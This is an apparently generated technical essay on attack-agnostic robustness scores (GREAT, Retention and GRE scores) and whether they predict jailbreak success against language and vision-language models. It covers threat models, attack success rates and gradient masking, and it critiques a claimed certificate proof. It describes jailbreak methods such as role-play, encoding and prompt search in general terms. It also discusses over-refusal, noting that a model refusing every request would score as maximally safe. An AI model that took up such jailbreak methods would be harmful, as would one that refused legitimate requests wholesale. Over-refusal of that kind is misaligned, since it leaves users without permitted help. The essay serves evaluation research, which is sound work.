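# Attack-agnostic robustness scores from synthetic test pairs, and whether they predict jailbreak success

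## What is being measured, and what it is meant to predict

An attack-agnostic robustness score estimates how well an AI model resists jailbreaks without anyone running a jailbreak against it. The evaluator generates ordinary variations of a prompt or an image, sends them to the model, and measures how safe the answers are. The models are large language models, which answer text with text, and vision-language models, which also take images. The idea comes from research on how far an attacker would have to alter a picture before an image classifier mislabelled it. Such a score is only useful if it predicts something about real attacks.

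### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack that the model's user makes through prompts, "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Usually the attacker wants an answer that the model would refuse to give if asked plainly. They might present the request as role-play, encode it, or run a search program that tries many strings until one works. With a vision-language model, they can also alter the image. The target model is the model being evaluated.

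A threat model specifies what an attacker can see and change, and what resources they have. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box attackers, who send inputs and read answers, from white-box attackers, who also have the model's parameters and gradients (the derivatives that show which small changes to the input would push the output in a given direction). Both kinds can keep adjusting their prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who sends a single text prompt and can't try again after a refusal. A model that resists this attacker could still do very badly against the ones in *SoK*.

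A judge, which can be a classifier, a language model or a person, then decides whether the answer was harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function that takes the answer and the original request and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It matters that the judge sees the original request because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a disguise can change the wording so much that the disguised prompt no longer shows what the attacker wanted.

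The attack success rate is then a simple fraction:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of attack attempts with a harmful answer}}{\text{number of attack attempts evaluated}}$$

Suppose a team tries four attacks on each of 50 harmful requests, making 200 attempts. If the judge rules 30 of the answers harmful, the attack success rate is 15%. But if those 30 successes are spread over 20 different requests, then 40% of the requests had at least one successful attack. Papers call both figures the attack success rate. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) uses the second measure, counting a success for a harmful request if any of the 727 attack prompts sent for it works.

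Chouldechova and colleagues treat any such figure as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only relative to a threat model. The threat model, as they define it, must specify what counts as a harmful answer, which population of requests matters, and under what conditions the attacker works. If any of these changes, the fraction estimates a different probability. The choice of attack matters. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), one widely shared role-play template worked on the open model Vicuna but failed for every request on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The judging also matters, and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that the ranking of seven models depends on how one measures success.

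### Why teams want a test without attacks

*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023), which presents a method for image classifiers, divides robustness evaluation into two families. In attack-dependent evaluation, the evaluator devises the strongest attack they can and measures how the model performs against it. In attack-independent evaluation, the evaluator certifies or estimates the model's resistance from its behaviour on other inputs. Attack-agnostic scores for language models belong to the second family. People give three main reasons for wanting them.

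Cost is the easiest to document. Beyer and colleagues ran six attack methods against 33 open models, mostly under 10 billion parameters, and needed on average 1,731 seconds on an Nvidia H100 processor for each request. At that rate their 300 requests take about 144 processor-hours per model. Sending the same requests plainly takes about a second each, or five minutes in all. Scores built from synthetic variations save less, since the target model has to answer many variants of every item. Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, report a speed-up of up to 30 times over attacks on vision-language models, and Li, Chen and Ho (2026), in *GRE Score*, report 5 to 8 times for language models. (The baselines differ, so these ratios are only roughly comparable.)

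Another reason to use an attack-agnostic score is that it can be computed without access to a model's gradients. Many strong attacks on image classifiers need gradients, which companies don't provide when they sell access through an interface. Li and colleagues' score needs only the model's outputs, so they could apply it to GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, two commercial models of that period. This reason is weaker for language models than for classifiers, because most of the jailbreaks that Xu and colleagues catalogue need only black-box access.

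Another concern is that tests may rely on outdated attacks. Li and colleagues argue that a robustness figure obtained by attacking a model may not last, because there may be stronger attacks that nobody has found yet. NIST says similarly that defences often look very powerful but soon fail against attacks their designers didn't foresee. The MLCommons benchmark covers only known classes of attack, and its makers keep the specific attacks secret so that developers can't tune their models to them.

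A test that contains no attacks doesn't necessarily cover unknown ones, though the worry about them is reasonable. It may miss vulnerabilities to both known and unknown attacks. Either a proof or a track record of correct predictions is needed to connect the score to attacks. A track record is evidence of outcome validity if it shows that the score predicts actual jailbreak success and not just a related property.

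### Kinds of synthetic pair

A synthetic pair is a generated test item with two linked parts, and the generator is the model that produces the variations. Four kinds turn up in this literature:

- An image with a prompt. In the Retention Score, a diffusion model (an image generator that turns random noise into a picture) produces variants of a chosen image, and the evaluator puts each variant to the target model together with each of a set of prompts. A judge gives the probability that the answer is toxic, and the score averages the margin, meaning the probability of a safe answer minus that of a harmful one, with negative margins set to zero.
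- A request with its paraphrase. Li and colleagues also do the reverse, keeping the image fixed while a generator rewords the prompt. The GRE Score drops the image altogether and uses generated text with a margin in refusal scores, which its designers tried on eight language models.
- A plain request with a disguised version. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as written and then transformed by known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and they call the difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap.
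- A harmful request with a matched benign one. An example would be a request for help getting into someone else's email account, next to a request for help recovering one's own. The subject and vocabulary stay close while the harm disappears.

Attack-agnostic scores are computed from image variants and paraphrases. The MLCommons pairs are different, because rewriting a request as a jailbreak is itself an attack. These pairs separate how often a model gives unsafe answers to plain harmful requests from how much the jailbreak raises that rate. Two models with the same rate on plain requests can differ a lot in how much a jailbreak raises it.

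Matched benign requests guard against mistaking over-refusal for robustness. As Maple and colleagues remark, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Three of their eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. Those models may have recognised the jailbreak format and refused on sight, they may have failed to understand the transformed prompt, or the judge may have failed to decode the answers. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Benign requests in the same disguise would help test at least the first, since a model that refuses the format would refuse them too.

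### Average behaviour and the worst case

A score built on synthetic test pairs measures a model's average behaviour over ordinary variations of an input. To make a paraphrase, a generator draws a random vector and turns it into a sentence that means roughly the same as the original. No step steers towards wordings that would break the model, and the same is true of image variants. A jailbreaker searches for the input that works, so anything the score implies about attacks is an inference from the average to the worst case.

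The literature on classifiers has a precise way to put the difference. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) defines adversarial risk as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, $h$ is the classifier, $\delta$ is a change from a permitted set $\Delta$, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the output is. The supremum picks the most damaging permitted change for each input. Replacing it with an average over random changes would describe a different property, and a classifier can have one property without the other. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness to adversarial changes and robustness to random noise separately. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) starts from the observation that classifiers vulnerable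 to worst-case changes are often fairly robust to random noise.

Suppose that one phrasing in 200 of some harmful request gets a harmful answer. An evaluator who samples 20 phrasings at random will see no failures about 90% of the time, while an attacker who makes 727 independent draws from the same pool will find at least one about 97% of the time. Real attackers also learn from refusals and try prompts from outside the pool. NIST describes a class of jailbreaks, such as those using encoded text, that work because the model can understand the input but its safety training did not cover it. A generator trained to write natural paraphrases will rarely produce such inputs, even in a large sample. NIST also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an undesired behaviour, some prompt exists that triggers it, which is a reason for caution about average scores in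 general.

There are two defenses of the scores, one of them mathematical. For each generated image, Li and colleagues compute a lower bound on the smallest change that would flip the classifier's label. They then average these bounds, rather than just the classifier's performance on the images, so the score accounts for the worst-case change to each image. If the bound is valid, sampling is much less of a problem, at least for the kinds of changes the bound covers. Whether such a bound would still hold for a language model plus a judge is a separate question. Even with a valid bound, the score is still an average over inputs, while an attacker can choose the least protected input.

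The other, empirical reply is that the same safety training may drive both average and worst-case behaviour, so that models which do better on ordinary variations also tend to do better under attack. This seems plausible and doesn't depend on a theorem, but even if it holds for the models someone has tested, it might not hold for the next one.

### Three different predictions

A claim that a score "predicts jailbreak success" might mean that it predicts which of two models is more robust, what the success rate will be, or which prompts will succeed against a particular model. Testing each one requires a different statistic, and a score can predict one well and be useless for another.

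Rank correlation is the natural statistic for comparing models. Spearman's version ranks the models on each of two measures and calculates how well the rankings agree, from 1 for identical through 0 for unrelated to -1 for reversed. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line, on the same scale. Four hypothetical models might give harmful answers to 0%, 1%, 2% and 40% of plain requests, and to 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% of requests under attack. The rankings are identical, so the rank correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only about 0.74, because each additional point on the first measure goes with thirty points on the second among the first three models, but with only about half a point between the third and fourth.

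Beyer and colleagues used plain harmful requests as a proxy attack, a test that takes little compute and stands in for attacks that take more. Across model families, the success rate of these requests had a rank correlation of 0.94 with that of the full set of attacks. But plain requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time except on models that the full set broke almost completely, so a straight line fitted the relationship badly. A team could have used the plain requests to choose between two of these models, but not to tell whether attackers would succeed 30% or 80% of the time.

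Even a Pearson correlation of 1 between robustness scores and jailbreak success rates wouldn't be enough to predict those rates. It shows that a straight line fits the data, but prediction also requires knowing which line, and whether it holds for models that weren't used to fit it. The relevant evidence is the prediction error on new models, in percentage points.

Predicting which prompts succeed is a question about a single model, and the usual statistic is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen successful prompt above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a predictor that gave every failed prompt 0.010 and every successful one 0.011 would have an AUROC of 1, even though its outputs would be worthless as probabilities.

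A score that gives each model a single number can't distinguish between prompts, however well it ranks models. Per-request results may not help much either. In the MLCommons data, violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe answers to plain requests, 1.56% (three of 192 answers). Under attack, its rate rose to 16.67%, close to the 17.67% for sexual content, which had the highest rate on plain requests, 20.31%. Across all eleven hazard categories, the rank correlation between plain and attacked rates is about 0.48. These rates pool eight models, and the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers in its calibration set, so the exact correlation deserves little weight. Still, a team that looked only at plain requests would have ranked violent crime as its lowest concern, even though attacks increased the unsafe rate most in that category.

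## How a score is computed from synthetic pairs

Li and colleagues presented GREAT Score, the version for image classifiers, at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. The same three researchers adapted it to vision-language models as the Retention Score (AAAI 2025) and to language models as the GRE Score (ACL Findings, July 2026). GREAT Score and the Retention Score share one procedure:

1. Draw a random vector from a normal distribution and have the generator turn it into an image or a piece of text.
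2. Send the result to the target model, together with the other half of the pair if there is one.
3. Get the probability that the answer is safe and the probability that it is harmful. (For a classifier, these become the probabilities of the right label and of the likeliest wrong one.)
4. Subtract the second from the first. This is the margin, and it lies between -1 and 1.
5. Replace negative margins with zero.
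6. Average over all the answers.
7. Multiply by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, which is about 1.2533.

For $N$ answers from a model with a judge, the score is

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big\{p_i^{\text{safe}}-p_i^{\text{harm}},\,0\big\}$$

The designers multiply the margin by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ so that the score can be read as a distance, meaning how far someone would have to move the input before the answer turned harmful. To convert the margin to a distance, they divide it by the fastest rate at which it could fall. A function with values between 0 and 1, once averaged over standard Gaussian noise, can't change faster than $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ per unit of distance, and dividing by that is the same as multiplying by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$. The constant multiplies every model's score alike, so it can't affect a ranking, but it sets the maximum score at about 1.253. A model reaches the maximum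 if the judge is certain that every answer is safe.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a judge rates three answers from model A as safe with probabilities 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40. The harmful probabilities are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60, so the margins are 0.90, 0.60 and -0.20, and the negative margin is set to zero. The average is then 0.50, and the score is about 0.63. Model B gets a safe probability of 0.75 for all three answers, so its margins are all 0.50 and its score is also about 0.63.

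Model A's third answer was more likely harmful than not, even without an attack. None of model B's answers failed this way, though each is less clearly safe than model A's best two. Treating the models as equals can be defended when measuring their average safety margin, but it is hard to defend when judging whether an attacker can get a harmful answer, because the attacker only has to send model A the third input.

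Step 5 also treats a narrow failure the same as a complete one. If model A's third answer had a safe probability of 0.01, its score would still be 0.63. Without step 5, the score would be 0.54 for the narrow failure and 0.22 for the complete one. This step makes sense for a classifier, because if the label is already wrong, the smallest change needed to make it wrong is zero. For a chatbot, it means that a borderline remark counts the same as a full set of harmful instructions.

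A failed answer adds nothing to the score and a perfect one adds 1.2533 before averaging, so a score of $S$ allows any share of failed answers from zero up to $1 - S/1.2533$. For a score of 0.63, that is anywhere from none to about half. Evaluators could show the actual share by publishing the share of zero margins next to the average, since they have already computed it.

### GREAT Score

An image classifier doesn't need a judge. The evaluator asks the generator for an image of a particular class, so the correct label is known in advance, and the classifier reports its own confidence in each label. For a classifier $f$ with $K$ classes, a generator $G$, a random vector $z$ and a correct class $c$, Li and colleagues define the score of one image as

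$$g(G(z)) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\cdot\max\Big\{f_c(G(z)) - \max_{k\neq c} f_k(G(z)),\,0\Big\}$$

and GREAT Score as the average of $g$ over $n$ generated images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each made for a randomly chosen class:

$$S_{\text{GREAT}} = \frac{g(x_1)+g(x_2)+\dots+g(x_n)}{n}$$

They computed it for 17 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and for 5 trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They also tested six online services that predict a person's gender from a photograph. They generated faces in four groups (old, young, with eyeglasses and without) and used another classifier's output as the "true" gender, so that classifier's mistakes would affect the scores. Every service scored lower on faces with eyeglasses than on faces without them. BetaFace, for example, scored 0.547 with eyeglasses and 0.973 without.

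The formula needs confidences between 0 and 1, but a classifier's raw outputs can be any size, so the evaluator has to choose a function that converts them to that range. Li and colleagues used a sigmoid (which converts each output separately) for CIFAR-10 and a softmax (which makes the outputs add up to 1) for ImageNet. Either function keeps the predicted label but changes the confidence, which the score measures. Li and colleagues also offer a calibrated version, in which they run an established attack on every generated image and then adjust the function so that the scores match the attack results as closely as possible. Calibration raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's score from 0.124 to 1.116 and another's from 0.583 to 1.206, without changing either classifier. Across the four functions they compared, the best rank correlation each achieved with an attack-based ranking ranged from -0.50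 to 0.90.

A calibrated score also isn't attack-agnostic, since the evaluator needs attack results to compute it.

### Retention-I and Retention-T

A vision-language model answers in text and gives no probability that its answer is harmful, so the Retention Score adds a judge. Li and colleagues write $M$ for the target model and the judge combined. $M$ takes an image and a prompt and returns two probabilities, $M_{nt}$ for a non-toxic answer and $M_t$ for a toxic one. The superscript $+$ below means that negative values become zero.

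Retention-I varies the image. Given an image $I$, $n$ generated variants of it and $m$ prompts $T_1,\dots,T_m$, it is

$$R_I = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\cdot\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\{M_{nt}(G_I(z_i|I),T_j)-M_t(G_I(z_i|I),T_j)\big\}^{+}$$

Retention-T keeps the image fixed and rewords the prompts. Each paraphrase passes through an encoder $s$, which turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder $\psi$, which turns the numbers back into a sentence. If $T'_{ij} = \psi(s(G_T(z_i|T_j)))$ is the $i$-th paraphrase of the $j$-th prompt after this round trip, then

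$$R_T = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\cdot\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\{M_{nt}(I,T'_{ij})-M_t(I,T'_{ij})\big\}^{+}$$

The encoder and decoder convert between sentences and lists of numbers so that the score can be read as a distance. A small step in some direction has a natural meaning for lists of numbers but not for sentences.

The open models in these tests were the 13-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, all from 2023. The table lists the inputs to both scores. Its answer counts are calculated by assuming that every image was paired with every prompt, as the formula requires.

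| Test | Generator | Where the probabilities come from | Test items | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score, CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN2 | The classifier's own confidence | 500 images | 500 |
| GREAT Score, ImageNet | BigGAN | The classifier's own confidence | 500 images | 500 |
| GREAT Score, gender services | InterFaceGAN | The service's own confidence | 4 groups of 500 faces | 2,000 |
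| Retention-I, open models | Stable Diffusion | Perspective API | 4 groups of 50 faces, with 50 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts | 10,000 |
| Retention-I, commercial models | Stable Diffusion | Perspective API | 4 groups of 100 faces, with 20 prompts | 8,000 |
| Retention-T, open models | DiffuSeq | A 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model | 20 requests from AdvBench, with 50 paraphrases of each | 1,000 |

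RealToxicityPrompts is a set of sentence openings, and the 50 used here come from a subset that tends to produce toxic continuations. Perspective API is an online service that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. AdvBench is a list of 520 plainly harmful requests.

In the formula, the generator produces variants of a given image, but in the image experiment, Li and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a written description, such as a professional photograph of a woman's face, and it generated new faces from scratch. The published Retention-I scores are therefore averages over portraits of a kind of person. They don't describe how the tested model behaves around any particular picture, which is the behavior that the distance reading concerns.

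The faces also have nothing to do with the prompts. A typical pair combines an ordinary portrait with the opening of an offensive sentence, and the test checks whether the model finishes the sentence offensively. MiniGPT-4 averaged 0.577, InstructBLIP 0.513 and LLaVA 0.243. By the bound above, up to 54% of MiniGPT-4's answers could have failed before any attack.

### GRE Score

In the GRE Score's refusal margin, the score for refusing presumably replaces the safe probability, and the score for complying replaces the harmful one. Li and colleagues evaluated eight language models on five dimensions, each with its own datasets, covering ethics, safety protocols and possible misuse. All eight did worse on the robustness and privacy tasks than on the rest, and larger models didn't always do better than smaller ones.

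They compare their ranking of the models with one from *TRUSTLLM* (2024), a benchmark that tested 16 language models on more than 30 datasets. Its six dimensions are truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. The GRE Score's five dimensions probably overlap heavily with these, since both sets include robustness and privacy. Li and colleagues had described the method in 2024, in nearly the same words and with the same main findings for eight models, so the results published in 2026 probably describe models from 2024 or earlier.

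Refusals are easier to recognise than harm, but an answer can begin with an apology and then give the attacker everything they asked for, or comply in a way that helps nobody. A model that refuses every request would presumably get the maximum score. It isn't clear that refusing is the right behaviour on questions about ethics, so an average over five dimensions may mix resistance to jailbreaks with something else.

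### Paraphrases that change the request

Retention-T only makes sense if a paraphrase of a harmful request is still a harmful request. All five example paraphrases in Li and colleagues' appendix contain errors. One is about how to break into "a secure person for a program". Another ends before specifying which part of a government it is about. A third is a question about what data-destroying viruses are, which a model could answer with a dictionary definition.

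A safe answer to a garbled request is weak evidence of how the model would treat the original. The judge will usually still count a harmless reply as safe, whether it is shown the original request or the garbled one. Five examples out of 1,000 are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and nothing suggests that Li and colleagues picked them at random.

The effect on the score could be large. A target model with an average margin of 0.20 on intact paraphrases would score 0.25. If 30% of the paraphrases have lost their harmful meaning and the model gets a margin of 1 on each of those, its average margin rises to 0.44 and its score to 0.55. The broken paraphrases add the same amount to the average of every model tested on them, so the differences between models also shrink by 30%. The error can go the other way too. Strange wording may get past a model that has learned to refuse ordinary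 wording, which would lower its score for a reason unrelated to the meaning of the request. Checking each paraphrase for meaning before sending it would remove most of the inflation, but it would require another judge with errors of its own.

### Weak generators and small samples

The image versions have a milder form of the same problem. If the generator is asked for a cat and draws something closer to a dog, a classifier that correctly identifies a dog gets a zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a generated image may be ambiguous between classes, but treat this as outside the scope of their method. They also compared six generators on CIFAR-10 and found that those with a better inception score (an automatic measure of the quality and variety of generated images) gave model rankings closer to the attack-based one.

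Even their best generator seems to produce images that are easier than real ones. When they recomputed GREAT Score on 500 real test images, it was lower for 15 of the 17 classifiers and unchanged for the other two. The classifier that ranked first on generated images, at 0.583, ranked third on real ones, at 0.489. All 17 classifiers also resisted a standard set of attacks better on generated images than on the benchmark's real ones. This is to be expected, since a generator learns to produce typical examples. Synthetic items therefore probably overstate a model's robustness somewhat, by an amount that may depend on the model.

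There is also ordinary sampling error. Li and colleagues prove that the average over $n$ images is within $\epsilon$ of its long-run value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$n \geq \frac{32e\,\log(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

This formula requires about 128,000 images to estimate the score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. For the 500 images they used, the error bound at the same confidence is about 0.80, on a scale that ends at 1.253. The formula is very conservative, though. When they varied the number of images for one classifier, the score was already stable at 500.

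The theorem assumes independent samples, but Retention-T's 1,000 prompts are rewordings of only 20 requests. If a model treats all 50 rewordings of a request alike, the test effectively has only 20 observations. The three open models scored 0.342 (LLaVA), 0.207 (MiniGPT-4) and 0.164 (InstructBLIP) on this test. With so few requests, the gap between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP could easily come from which 20 Li and colleagues drew.

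### The judge's confidence

An attack success rate requires only a yes-or-no verdict from the judge, but a margin requires a probability, so two judges that agree on every verdict can still produce very different scores. Suppose one judge assigns every answer a 0.99 probability of being safe and another assigns 0.70. Both classify every answer as safe, but the first judge's margins are 0.98 and the model's score is 1.23, while the second judge's margins are 0.40 and the score is 0.50. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same judge, and even an update to the judge could change a score when the target model hasn't changed.

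In Retention-T, the Llama judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 by how far it breaks a usage policy, rather than giving a probability. Li and colleagues don't state how they convert the rating into the two probabilities, and the conversion affects how intermediate ratings are scored. If the probability of harm rises in equal steps from 0 at a rating of 1 to 1 at a rating of 5, an answer rated 3 has a margin of zero. If only a 5 counts as harmful, the same answer has a margin of 1. A model that always got a 3 would score 0 under the first rule and 1.25 under the second.

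Retention-I has a different problem because it relies on Perspective API, which detects abusive language. A polite and accurate explanation of how to commit a crime would probably get a low toxicity rating and so a high margin. In their appendix, Li and colleagues call Perspective API "suboptimal" for harmful instructions, which is why they switched to the Llama judge in the text experiment.

The two halves of the Retention Score therefore measure different failures. LLaVA has the lowest Retention-I of the three open models and the highest Retention-T. Between the two tests, Li and colleagues changed the part of the pair that varies, the prompts, the kind of harm and the judge. Any one of these changes could explain the reversal, so the scores don't establish that LLaVA's weakness lies in how it handles images.

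### The commercial models and the ceiling

Li and colleagues also computed Retention-I for the two commercial systems, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision. Gemini's customers could choose how much harmful content to block, from none to most, and the researchers tested all four settings. The last column of the table applies the bound from the two-model example.

| System | Average Retention-I | Largest possible share of failed answers |
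|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision, blocking none | 0.2471 | 80.3% |
| Gemini Pro Vision, blocking few | 1.1930 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4V | 1.2059 | 3.8% |
| Gemini Pro Vision, blocking some | 1.2379 | 1.2% |
| Gemini Pro Vision, blocking most | 1.2453 | 0.6% |

The large jump between the first two rows may have had little to do with the Gemini model itself. When the filter blocked a prompt, Gemini returned an error message, which Li and colleagues counted as an answer with zero toxicity. A blocked prompt therefore gets a margin of 1 and the maximum score. If the filter had blocked prompts at random, it would have had to block about 94% of them to raise the average from 0.247 to 1.193. It presumably blocked mainly the worst ones, so the real share, which Li and colleagues don't report, may be lower.

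Counting a block as safe is defensible if the aim is to evaluate the whole product, since a customer who gets an error message hasn't received anything harmful. But the higher Gemini scores are then very weak evidence about the underlying model. An attacker who got a prompt past the filter would face a model that scored 0.247 without it. A filter that blocked every request would get a perfect score of 1.253, and the test wouldn't reveal the problem because it includes no benign requests.

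The other four results are just under the maximum and within 0.053 of one another. Gemini's two strictest settings differ by 0.007, which is less than the variation between groups of faces within either setting. With the "block some" setting, for example, Gemini scored 1.232 on young faces and 1.249 on old ones. Li and colleagues write that GPT-4V falls between the settings that block some and most, but by their figures it falls between few and some.

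Small differences near the top of the 0-to-1.253 scale can still matter. If no margin had fallen below zero, a score of 1.193 would correspond to an average harmful probability of 2.4%, and a score of 1.245 to 0.3%. The score rises by about 4% while the harmful probability falls by a factor of more than seven. Someone who can send thousands of prompts would notice that difference between the two settings.

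## Whether the scores give a mathematical guarantee

Li and colleagues claim more for the Retention Score than that it summarises how safely a model behaves. They call it a certificate, meaning a proof that no attack within a given distance can succeed. Take an image $I$ and a prompt $T$ that together get a safe answer. According to their theorem, with enough generated samples,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 < R_I} M_{nt}(I+\delta,\,T)\ \geq\ 0.5$$

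Here $\delta$ is any change to the image and $\|\delta\|_2$ is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. If $R_I$ is 1.2, no method can produce a toxic answer by changing the image by less than 1.2. The theorem includes the same claim for prompts, using Retention-T. Li and colleagues also describe GREAT Score as a certified lower bound on the average distance to the nearest misclassified image, and claim a "textual robustness certificate" for the GRE Score.

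The proof published for GREAT Score and the Retention Score has a gap, and simple counterexamples show that the theorem is false as stated.

### CLEVER and its estimated constant

The distance reading goes back to CLEVER, a 2018 score for image classifiers that Chen helped design. It relies on the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which a function can change. If a classifier's margin on some image is 0.6, and the margin can't fall by more than 3 per unit of distance, then an attacker has to move the image by at least 0.2 to bring the margin to zero. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove the general version. For an image $x_0$ with predicted class $c$, the label can't change as long as

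$$\|\delta\|_2 \leq \min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{L_j}$$

where $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of the difference $f_c - f_j$.

The theorem is sound, but it requires the true constant. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid but usually far too pessimistic figure, and exact methods work only on very small networks. Weng and colleagues therefore estimate the constant near each image. They sample batches of random points around the image, compute the function's steepness at each point, and keep the largest value from each batch. They then fit a probability distribution to these maxima and use its upper end point as their estimate.

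Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable classifier, rounding each colour value to one of 255 levels. The classifier loses a little precision but otherwise works as before. Because the staircase is flat almost everywhere, the evaluator measures a slope of zero at nearly every random point and concludes that the classifier hardly reacts to its input. The same happens with other kinds of gradient masking, which are defences that make gradients useless to an attacker without making the model harder to fool.

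A staircase function has jumps, and CLEVER is only meant for functions without them. Goodfellow anticipated this objection by replacing each jump with a very steep, narrow ramp. The function then has a huge Lipschitz constant, but random points are unlikely to land on a ramp. He also pointed out that rounding inside a computer can produce unintended flat stretches, and that an evaluator who gets a good score has no warning of this.

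Six months later, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is meant for people who can see inside the network. Such people know about the staircase and can compute gradients as though it weren't there. Weng and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two kinds of masking, and masking no longer raised the score. The average score, measured towards the second most likely class, was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

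This deals with masking that the evaluator knows about. Goodfellow had already granted that a user who knows the cause can work around it, and the reply doesn't turn an estimate into a bound. The history of one defence suggests that the worry was practical. In their first paper, Weng and colleagues counted it in CLEVER's favour that networks with "defensive distillation" got better scores. In the second, they listed defensive distillation as a form of gradient masking that attackers can bypass. (They compute CLEVER from the network's raw outputs, which they say avoids the problem.)

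Later descriptions mostly agree with Goodfellow. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a soundness problem in CLEVER, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents it as a sampling-based estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Li and colleagues also write that CLEVER's local score isn't a certified radius. They wanted a score that doesn't require estimating the constant.

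### The step from random numbers to pixels

They get their constant, and with it the factor of $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, from a lemma about averaging. For any function $h$ with values between 0 and 1, let $H(u)$ be the average of $h(u+z)$ when $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. Then

$$|H(u)-H(v)| \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\|u-v\|_2$$

The lemma is correct. However jagged $h$ is, its average under a bell curve changes slowly as the curve shifts, because a slightly shifted bell curve overlaps almost completely with the original.

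Write $m(x)$ for the margin on image $x$, with negative values set to zero. A generator turns a Gaussian vector $z$ into an image $G(z)$, so the lemma applies to $h(z) = m(G(z))$ and gives

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[m(G(z+u))]-\mathbb{E}[m(G(z))]\,\big| \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\|u\|_2$$

In their appendix, Li and colleagues instead write

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[m(G(z)+\delta)]-\mathbb{E}[m(G(z))]\,\big| \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\|\delta\|_2$$

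These inequalities look alike but concern different changes. The vector $u$ alters the random numbers that go into the generator, while $\delta$ alters the pixels that come out, as an attacker does. The lemma doesn't relate the two, and for a general generator the second inequality doesn't follow. Li and colleagues reuse the argument for the Retention Score, where they introduce the corresponding inequality with the word "suppose" and don't derive it.

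No published review or reply seems to discuss this step. The objection therefore has no authority behind it beyond the algebra, but a one-dimensional example is enough to check it. Let the "image" be a single number, and let the generator be $G(z) = 0.01z$. Let the margin be 1 when the image is within 0.1 of zero and 0 everywhere else. (Adding 0.5 throughout would put the images in the usual range for pixels and change nothing.)

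A generated image falls outside the safe region only if $z$ is more than 10 standard deviations from zero, which happens less than once in $10^{22}$ draws. The average margin is therefore almost exactly 1, and the score is about 1.25. But shifting the images by 0.2 moves almost all of them out of the safe region, and the average margin drops from 1 to 0. By the inequality in the appendix, the drop should be at most $0.798 \times 0.2$, or about 0.16. The average distance from a generated image to the nearest failure is about 0.09, so the score, which is supposed to be a lower bound on that distance, is more than 13 times too high.

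The lemma still holds here. Shifting $z$ by 0.2 moves the image by only 0.002, which doesn't change the average margin. Moving the image by 0.2 requires shifting $z$ by 20, and the lemma then allows the average margin to drop by up to 16. Since the margin never exceeds 1, this bound doesn't rule out any possible drop.

For this generator, multiplying the score by 0.01 fixes the problem and gives a bound of 0.0125 on the shift that could bring the average margin to zero. Real generators stretch some directions and shrink others, so a single factor wouldn't be enough. They also typically turn a few random numbers into many more pixel values (3,072 even for a small CIFAR-10 picture), and most ways of altering those pixels lead to images that the generator can't produce. A classifier could be rewritten to mislabel every such image without changing its score. That example is artificial, but research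 on robustness exists because real classifiers do well on ordinary pictures and fail on nearly identical ones.

### From an average to each item

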